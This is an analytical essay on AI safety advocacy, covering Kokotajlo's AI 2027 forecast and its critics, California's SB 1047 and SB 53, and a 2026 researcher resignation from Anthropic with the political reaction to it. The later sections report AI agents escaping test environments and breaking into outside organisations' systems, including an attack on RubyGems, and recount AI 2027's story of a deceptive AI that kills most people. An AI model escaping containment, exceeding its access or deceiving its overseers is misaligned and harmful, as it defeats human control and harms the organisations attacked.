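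The researchers who left OpenAI probably influenced the bill's contents, given the resemblance, the reference to exit agreements and Grassley's correspondence with the company. The bill has supporters in both parties but has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and according to Grassley, 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support. By mid-2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* recorded no further action, and only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored the bill.

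### From leaver to forecaster

Kokotajlo had a reputation as a forecaster before he joined OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. He correctly predicted that chatbots would become popular, that companies would spend $100 million on training a single model, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that models would perform better when they worked through a problem in steps.

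He underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He thought AI would match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but in 2022 Meta announced a system that played at a strong human level. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened far less than he described. His record is still impressive, because he wrote down many specific claims when few people were paying attention. But it is a single record, and it became famous because it went well. Many people made predictions about AI in 2021, and some of them would look good today by chance alone.

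After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It tells the story of OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next:

- By March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which can do the programming involved in AI research as well as the best human and more quickly and cheaply.
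- By September its AI systems have made research about 50 times faster, so that a week brings roughly as much progress as a year of human work.
- By the end of the year it has superintelligence.

Meanwhile, Chinese spies steal one of the models, and OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them. The story then has two endings. In one, the company carries on because it fears losing to China, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system that people can control, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

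A scenario like AI 2027 has an advantage over a statement like the 22-word one of 2023 because readers can see how the authors think each step leads to the next, and can object to a particular step. But a vivid story can also seem more likely than it is. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though each step would seem probable to the reader.

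### The vice president reads it

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a columnist for *The New York Times*, that he had read Kokotajlo's work and worried about the subject. Kokotajlo had been on Douthat's podcast the week before. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

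This is good evidence of attention at the highest level. But no one has traced a decision to *AI 2027*, and the administration's policy in the following months suggests that the forecast had little influence. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, aimed to remove regulations and build data centres faster. It also supported research into how AI models work and tests for dangers to national security. The AI Futures Project would welcome both, but other researchers and officials had been asking for them long before *AI 2027* was published.

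Vance's answer also shows a difficulty with the story. AI 2027 presents a race with China as the reason OpenBrain ignores its own staff's warnings. A reader who accepts that the race is close may conclude that the countries must agree to slow down, or that America must win, and Kokotajlo could not control which conclusion politicians would draw. The forecast did make him much better known, and he still had that larger audience when he shared Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026.

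### Has the forecast held up?

Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* when *AI 2027* came out that the forecast did not seem to be based on scientific evidence. The same month, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that even very capable AI would take decades to change the world, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and many kinds of knowledge come only from trying things in the real world. This objection applies less to an AI company improving its own software than to hospitals or factories, but it applies strongly to the later parts of the forecast, in which robots and new industries spread within a year or two.

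The most detailed attack concerned the mathematics. One of the models behind the date used the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs for it) that a system completes half the time. This horizon had been doubling every several months. The forecasters gave a large weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal pointed out what this assumption does. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

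*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = *T* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. Under this assumption, the present ability of AI systems therefore hardly affects the date. Titotal also found errors in the code and complained that a widely shared graph did not show what the model calculated.

Lifland acknowledged several errors and corrected them. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that people who can manage a task of several years can usually manage a longer one, so an AI might eventually have no limit on the length of task it can manage. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but not for the specific figure of 10%. He and his coauthors also said their dates rested on their overall judgment and not on the model alone. If so, the model's precise-looking output gave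 readers too much confidence in what was largely an informed guess.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI (the date he thought it as likely to arrive before as after) was already 2028, and his co-authors' were mostly later. By November 2025 he was saying about 2030. A new model that the group released at the end of that year put full automation of coding several years later than the old one had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then shortened the forecasts again, citing faster progress. Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a lab's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

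Critics asked why *AI 2027* should keep its name when its main author expected AGI in 2030. The authors replied that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication, when their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can differ from the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and all earlier years 10%, and the remaining 70% is spread over many later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably come later. The explanation is sound, but the authors could have expected most people to read the title they chose as a prediction.

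A good forecaster should change a forecast when the evidence changes, but people who remember only the title *AI 2027* will think the warning failed if 2027 passes without the events it described.

In early 2026 the AI 2027 team graded their predictions for 2025. They found that the progress they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of their descriptive predictions were on track. At a steady 65%, the 32 months between publication and the arrival of superintelligence in the scenario would become about 49, ending in spring 2029. They deserve credit for publishing a less than flattering grade. But they also chose the measures, and the predictions for 2025 were the easy ones, since they mostly described better coding assistants and more spending. Nobody can yet grade the distinctive claims, that AI will speed up AI research enormously and that companies will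 lose control of the result, because they concern 2027 and later.

### Leave, speak or stay quiet

Safety researchers disagree about whether to follow Kokotajlo's example. Those who prefer to stay say that a safety researcher inside a lab can improve how the company trains and tests its models, and can be present when its leaders make important decisions. Resigning gives up that chance permanently. It may also weaken the remaining safety team, particularly at a company that has already lost half its safety staff.

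Many of them would not campaign publicly while employed either. A researcher who condemns the industry in an interview may lose permission to give interviews, and senior managers may start to see the whole safety team as troublemakers. A memo to colleagues might change more minds at less risk. One lab researcher doubted that public statements from a few dozen employees, out of thousands, would add much when Hinton had already said the same thing.

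Supporters of speaking out think silence misleads people. If safety researchers appear in public only to discuss their technical work, listeners may assume that the experts have the problem under control. Some politicians have reportedly asked why the labs' own staff don't ask governments to stop the labs if the danger is so great. Supporters also think that if even a dozen respected employees of one lab spoke out, it could become easier for others to do so, and that a researcher who isn't allowed to mention the danger should quit and say so. A former employee of two labs recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while he worked there, though in hindsight he could seldom name anything worth fearing. Staying quiet can reinforce that fear, because each person sees that nobody else is talking.

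The effects of a public resignation are easier to see than those of efforts inside a company. A researcher who persuades a manager to delay an unsafe model may never be able to mention it, and failed internal efforts are just as hard to see. The Superalignment team is a partial exception. Its leaders had senior positions and an explicit promise of resources but still left or gave up, which is discouraging for those who favour staying. However, one company's experience doesn't show that researchers elsewhere would fail too.

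Judging by the exit agreements, whether a researcher should go public or stay depends largely on what they know. OpenAI changed its conduct within a week because Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and the former employees' documents revealed something outsiders could check. A researcher who has such evidence and cannot get the company to act on it has a strong case for going public. A researcher with only a general fear of superintelligence would be repeating what more famous people have said, and might well do more good by staying, if someone in the company is listening.

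## California's AI safety bills, 2024 to 2026

Some of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the developers of the largest AI models responsible for preventing disasters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it in February of that year. Equally eminent researchers campaigned against it. The governor vetoed the bill and signed a weaker one a year later, so comparing the two texts shows how much of what the advocates wanted became law.

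### What SB 1047 would have required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, developers had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. They also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 they would need an outside audit of their compliance every year.

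In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and lobby for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which later issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the nonprofit behind the one-sentence statement of 2023. In John Kingdon's terms, the AI safety community was now supplying a finished proposal as well as a warning.

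Legislators amended the bill at least six times between May and late August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). In August they accepted several changes that Anthropic had suggested:

- The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor precautions unless they had caused harm or created an imminent threat.
- Developers no longer risked prosecution for perjury over what they told the state about safety.
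- A nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency replaced a planned new regulator, a change also described in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley still opposed it, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024).

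### Experts against experts

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, and their fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun opposed it.

| Expert | Position | Argument | Interest that critics could point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | For | The bill was the least that effective regulation required | No stake in a frontier lab, but reputations tied to the warning |
| More than 100 current and former lab employees | For | The most powerful models may soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier | Ties to rival labs, though many also held shares in companies the bill would burden |
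| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | Against | The bill would discourage people from sharing models and hurt universities and small companies | Co-founded a start-up funded by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that fought the bill |
| Andrew Ng, founder of Google's deep learning team | Against | Laws should regulate harmful uses, not a general-purpose technology | Runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups |
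| LeCun | Against | The fear of extinction is an illusion, and the bill would hold back research | Worked for Meta, which opposed the bill |

Both sides attacked their opponents' motives. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety, and critics said he would profit from the audits the bill required. In July 2024 he gave up his shares and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same. This was a costly signal of sincerity, but it would have been stronger before anyone complained, because even an insincere person might sell to end an embarrassing story. Supporters of the bill pointed to Li's investors. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researchers, wrote that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill.

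The experts were also arguing about two different subjects. Hinton and LeCun disagreed about how dangerous future models would be, and their research is relevant to that question. Li and Ng mostly argued about the bill's effect on start-ups and on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Expertise in computer science gives only limited authority on those effects, because they depend on the wording of the law and on how companies would respond.

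Li's warning about open models was partly right. She feared that developers would stop sharing their models if the law required them to be able to shut those models down. The bill's final text required this ability only for models a developer still controlled. But it also made developers take reasonable care over versions that other people had cheaply modified, and a company that gives its model away cannot supervise every modification.

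### What the pollsters asked

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, commissioned a poll in which 28% of respondents supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Pollsters told respondents that the bill would create a new regulatory agency and that small start-ups could face tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats". They also said that companies might leave California, and mentioned no benefits. The claim about start-ups was misleading, because the bill's main duties would have applied only to companies that spent over $100 million on computing to train a model, or over $10 million to modify one.

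The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours regulation, found 59% support for the bill and 20% opposition in July 2024. It told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It did not mention any costs. After the veto, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, relied on favourable polling in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

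Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so they were judging the description they had just read. The polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety testing but disliked fining small companies. They can't show how voters would have judged the actual bill after hearing both sides.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

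Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted the advocates' main premise. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. But he objected that the bill decided which models to regulate by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", while large models would face strict rules even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and where people use them. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

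Newsom's stated reason does not fully explain the veto, because the law he signed a year later also selects models by computing power, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He could reply that a crude threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure than in one that creates liability, but that would make liability the real obstacle, and the companies had objected to it all along. The state's Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto, arguing that the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's position at tremendous risk (CalChamber, 2024).

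### What survived in SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state design workable safeguards. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders and so helped decide what would follow the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended prioritizing transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, calls the resulting bill, SB 53, a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

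Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and expanded it after the report. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
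| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but the developer must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
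| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents |

The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Each company writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking the framework or making misleading statements about it. The law therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable, but a company can still promise little. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

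SB 53's penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's would have been. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, but only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. SB 53 lets the state fine a large company for failing to publish a document or report an incident, even if nobody gets hurt.

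SB 53 changed the definition of an incident as well as the deadline for reporting one. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. If one of the OpenAI engineers whom Saunders described to the Senate had stolen a model and sold it to a foreign government, and nobody had yet been harmed, SB 1047 would probably have required a report, but SB 53 would not.

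SB 53 kept whistleblower protection in a narrower form. Both bills protect an employee who reports a serious danger to the authorities even if the company has broken no law. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter had complained that existing law lacked this protection. SB 53 also requires large companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and if an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have imposed it anyway. But SB 53 covers only employees with formal responsibility for critical risks, so most engineers must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Neither bill gives employees a right to take confidential information to journalists.

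### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

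Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The new version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office, but cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, legislators approved a ban on releasing dangerous models and the governor got it removed. Illinois's SB 315 also follows the approach of regulating the developers of the most powerful models.

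### Two bills signed the day after a warning

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI systems. Under SB 813, the state will designate expert organisations to assess AI systems, and under AB 1405 it will register AI auditors. Neither law requires AI companies to undergo audits, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains.

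Given the dates, the warning could not have prompted the laws, but a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that it did. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 813, encouraged that impression by saying that "just this week" people had learned that the most powerful AI systems were a real threat to humanity, according to La Nación's *California cambia las reglas para auditar la inteligencia artificial*.

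| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Legislators introduce both bills |
| 27 January 2026 | The Senate passes an early version of SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 |
| 31 August 2026 | The legislative session ends, with both bills already passed |
| 8 September 2026 | Coxon publishes his post |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs both bills |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom orders officials to carry out parts of both laws about a year early |

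FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026) shows when that bill was introduced and first voted on in the Senate, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) shows when the other bill was introduced. The session closed on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026), so legislators had finished with both bills at least a week before the post. AB 1405 probably passed before 31 August, since Sepulveda's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) records no action on it that day. SB 813 passed its final votes 37 to 0 and 53 to 4, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

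The post could still have affected Newsom's decision to sign, or to sign that day. But he had to act on the session's remaining bills by 30 September, so a signature could easily have followed a warning by coincidence. If a governor signed a bill on a random day out of 30, the chance that the day would fall in the week after a particular warning would be 7 in 30, or about 23%. If he signed five AI bills independently, the chance that at least one signing would fall in that week would be 1 − (23/30)⁵, or about 73%. The second figure is too high because governors often sign related bills together, but a signature soon after a warning is still weak evidence that the warning caused it.

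Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). An early version would have helped developers of certified models in court by presuming that they had taken reasonable care, but legislators dropped that presumption, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. McNerney said that the bill carried out a main recommendation of the governor's expert group, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*. The group's 2025 report is therefore much more likely to have influenced the law than a post from September 2026.

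Newsom's order of 18 September is a more plausible effect of that month's warnings, because it came ten days after Coxon's post and asked experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. But AI agents had broken into real organisations that summer, and Newsom cited recent incidents when he signed the bills, so he had other reasons to hurry.

### Who changed the law

The advocates' greatest contribution was getting a detailed bill before the legislature. Wiener might have written an AI bill without the sponsors, but probably not one about mass casualties and models that escape control. Two of the three sponsors also backed SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk still includes those dangers. Hinton and Bengio's endorsements gave legislators a respectable reason to vote for SB 1047, but it's unclear whether the endorsements changed many votes, and they did not persuade the governor.

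The companies did more to decide how strict the law would be. Anthropic obtained changes to SB 1047 before the vote, and SB 53 left out the duties that other companies had fought. The companies' earlier promises also made SB 53 easier to pass. According to its preamble, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. They could therefore hardly claim that publishing one was impossible. Some might have continued without a law, but a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient.

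Wiener kept pursuing the issue after losing, and accepted a narrower bill that Newsom would sign. Because of the veto, the advocates lost a year and most of the liability provisions they wanted, but it also led to an expert report that both sides could accept. Li and Bengio disagreed about how dangerous AI was and how a safety law would affect research, but they still agreed that the public should know what the companies were doing. SB 53 mostly requires this kind of disclosure.

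## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the attention it drew, 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. About a week later, the post had more than 170 million views by X's count. Other AI researchers had given warnings much like his for years, to far smaller audiences.

### The post

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his central claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by 2030. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press.

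Coxon was describing what AI developers believe, not estimating how likely the catastrophe is. Other developers could confirm or deny his claim, which made it easier to check than a forecast. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction and that the most senior were the most worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

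Journalists soon conflated the statements. The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026) attributed Hubinger's 10% figure to Coxon, although Coxon was writing about the years to 2030 and Hubinger about the years to 2036.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed the rest of the thread in Turkish, including Coxon's explanation of why people with such fears keep building AI. He thought many at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to be first because nobody else would behave responsibly. He was hopeful that American labs could agree on a slower pace, and wrote that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by urging other lab researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions. He was mainly addressing his former colleagues and did not ask Congress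 to pass a particular bill.

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story the same day, in an article that To Vima republished. Coxon told the newspaper that things could be out of control "by the end of next year" and that colleagues used words like "endgame" for what was coming. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and thought its efforts were sincere, but he had concluded that no company could safely build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He thought it "kind of insane" that this work was happening on laptops in San Francisco rather than in a desert bunker, as in the Manhattan Project.

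The post had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026), and over 115 million by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) gave a figure of 159 million on 10 September. Growth then slowed sharply. The newsletter Understanding AI reported over 170 million views the following week, and Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026) reported 171 million. About 93% of those 171 million views came in the first two days.

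The post had 171 million views, which Kleine Zeitung mistook for the number of people who had read it. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views without reading the post. The story also reached people who don't use X. Coxon gave interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News, the singer Sheryl Crow wrote about him on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction.

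### What members of Congress said

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action that week, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Reuters, in *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, published in The Straits Times, judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from lab staff because it included lawmakers who are seldom forceful in debates about AI.

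Some of the strongest statements came from members of Congress who were already working on AI bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a proposed ban on superintelligence the week before. Casar now wrote "This is an emergency" and asked colleagues to pass the ban, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for his bill to require an off switch in AI systems. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". He also mentioned a bill he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Thune had told Reuters in July that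 he had been working on the bill "for quite a while".

These people already held their views, and the post gave them an occasion to repeat them. That is useful to a campaign, but it is not a change of mind. Better evidence of wider attention is that people less associated with the subject joined in. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal money, called for new rules, as did Mark Kelly and Chris Murphy, who may run for president in 2028. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that Congress could not ignore AI but that "we need AI to flourish".

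One senior House Democrat, to whom Solender promised anonymity, was blunter. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This private remark may be a better guide to how some colleagues felt, because a politician has little to lose by publicly agreeing that extinction would be bad. The "dozens" were also a small part of Congress, since even 50 members would be under a tenth of the 535, and the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of hurry.

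### More researchers explain why they left

Within a week, three more safety researchers said publicly that they had left a frontier lab. Newspapers presented their departures as coming after Coxon's, but at least two of the three had left before he posted.

Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) on 11 September, about two weeks after leaving. He was joining METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. He had planned to explain his departure later, but Coxon's resignation made him want to do so at once. Benton said the public could not judge the danger while progress inside AI companies was invisible. He wanted the companies to report safety incidents and near misses, disclose how close they were to recursive self-improvement, and let outsiders assess their safety work.

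Josh Engels wrote on 12 September that he had left Google DeepMind three weeks earlier, also for METR, and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He saw "a terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years, though he did not know the exact probability. Two days later Bilal Chughtai announced that he had recently resigned from DeepMind's safety team. He wrote, in nearly the same words as Coxon, that he "too" was extremely concerned and "earnestly" believed AI could kill us, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026).

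Coxon's post therefore probably influenced when these researchers spoke, and perhaps how, but not whether Benton and Engels left. That effect still has some importance. Supporters of speaking out had long argued that a few respected voices could make it easier for others to do the same, and events in the first week after the post roughly fit that argument.

### The resignations of February 2026

Seven months earlier, two other researchers had left frontier labs and publicly explained why. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and other dangers. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, he described constant pressure, within himself and the company, to set aside "what matters most". He planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared the company would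 come to exploit what people confide to a chatbot.

| | Sharma | Hitzig | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The world is in peril from AI and much else | Advertising could be used to manipulate ChatGPT's users | AI developers believe that AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Clarity | A long letter with footnotes and few details about Anthropic | A specific complaint about one business decision | Short sentences that made sense out of context |
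| Timing | Before the summer's break-ins by AI agents | Before the break-ins | About two months after the first one became public |
| Support from serving colleagues | Nothing comparable to Coxon's | Nothing comparable to Coxon's | Hubinger and Marks agreed publicly within a day |

Reporters had trouble saying what Sharma was accusing anybody of. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called his letter one of the wackiest its writer had ever read and noted that it cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism". The headline also overstated his role. Sharma had led one research team, as the article itself said, and Anthropic had to make clear that he had not been its head of safety. The inflated title probably brought him more readers, but it also let the company respond to his vague warning by correcting his job title.

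Hitzig's complaint was clear, and readers could check it by opening ChatGPT. But it was about advertising and privacy rather than survival, so the smaller reaction to it does little to explain why Coxon's warning spread. Sharma is the closer comparison, since he left the same company over similar fears. Coxon was more junior and less specialized in safety than Sharma, so rank and expertise can't explain why he drew more attention.

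### What else was happening

A great deal of other news about AI came out in the two months before Coxon's post and the week after it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | People protest against data centres across the United States, and New York's governor halts construction of large ones for a year |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in, which OpenAI's agents had carried out |
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic announce, about a week apart, that their models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers |
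| July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Early September | OpenAI tells reporters that its latest model is artificial general intelligence |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for "extreme caution" |
| 8 September | Coxon posts his resignation |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth break-in |
| 11 September | Researchers report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software repository, in May |
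| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |

The break-ins probably mattered most. In 2023 and 2024, anyone who warned about losing control of AI had to ask the audience to imagine it. By September 2026 there were real, small-scale cases. PBS mentioned them when it reported the resignation, and Marks cited them in his thread. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) describes the two disclosures that followed within three days of Coxon's post. These disclosures gave readers who doubted him new evidence to consider.

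More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei, Pachocki and Coxon. They asked for tools that could deliberately slow the automation of AI research, and for governments to coordinate on a system that could do it. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they reasoned that society might need the option of buying time, but that competition put companies under strong pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown yet, which made the letter easier to sign than the pause letter of 2023. The letter also means that Coxon's worries were known within the industry by September.

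Anger over data centres has little to do with extinction risk. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* treats the nationwide protests and the agents' escapes as separate stories. The New York order applied only to sites using more than 50 megawatts, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. But people who already resent an AI company for building nearby may be more willing to believe that it is reckless in other ways. Warnings about AI would then have a larger sympathetic audience than in 2023.

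In his essay, Amodei called for a slower pace of development, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. One of his proposals was to give independent auditors the same access to frontier models as a company's own employees. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind supported him, as did Elon Musk. The essay came four days after Coxon's post, when the post already had well over 90% of its views, so it can't explain why the post spread, but it may have kept the subject in the news. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that attention surged after Coxon's post and that the chief executives' calls then added to it.

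The uproar over Coxon's resignation may also have led Amodei to write the essay, or to publish it sooner. But Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and had already urged the industry to slow down, so he could well have published something similar anyway.

### Why this warning and not the others

Hubinger's case helps to separate the causes, because he had been saying much the same thing for years. In a 2022 talk he guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so, and few people outside the field noticed. In September 2026 his reply to Coxon got 41 million views. The speaker and the message had hardly changed, so most of the difference in attention must come from the circumstances, including the break-ins, Anthropic's size and fame, and Coxon's post, which sent readers to the reply.

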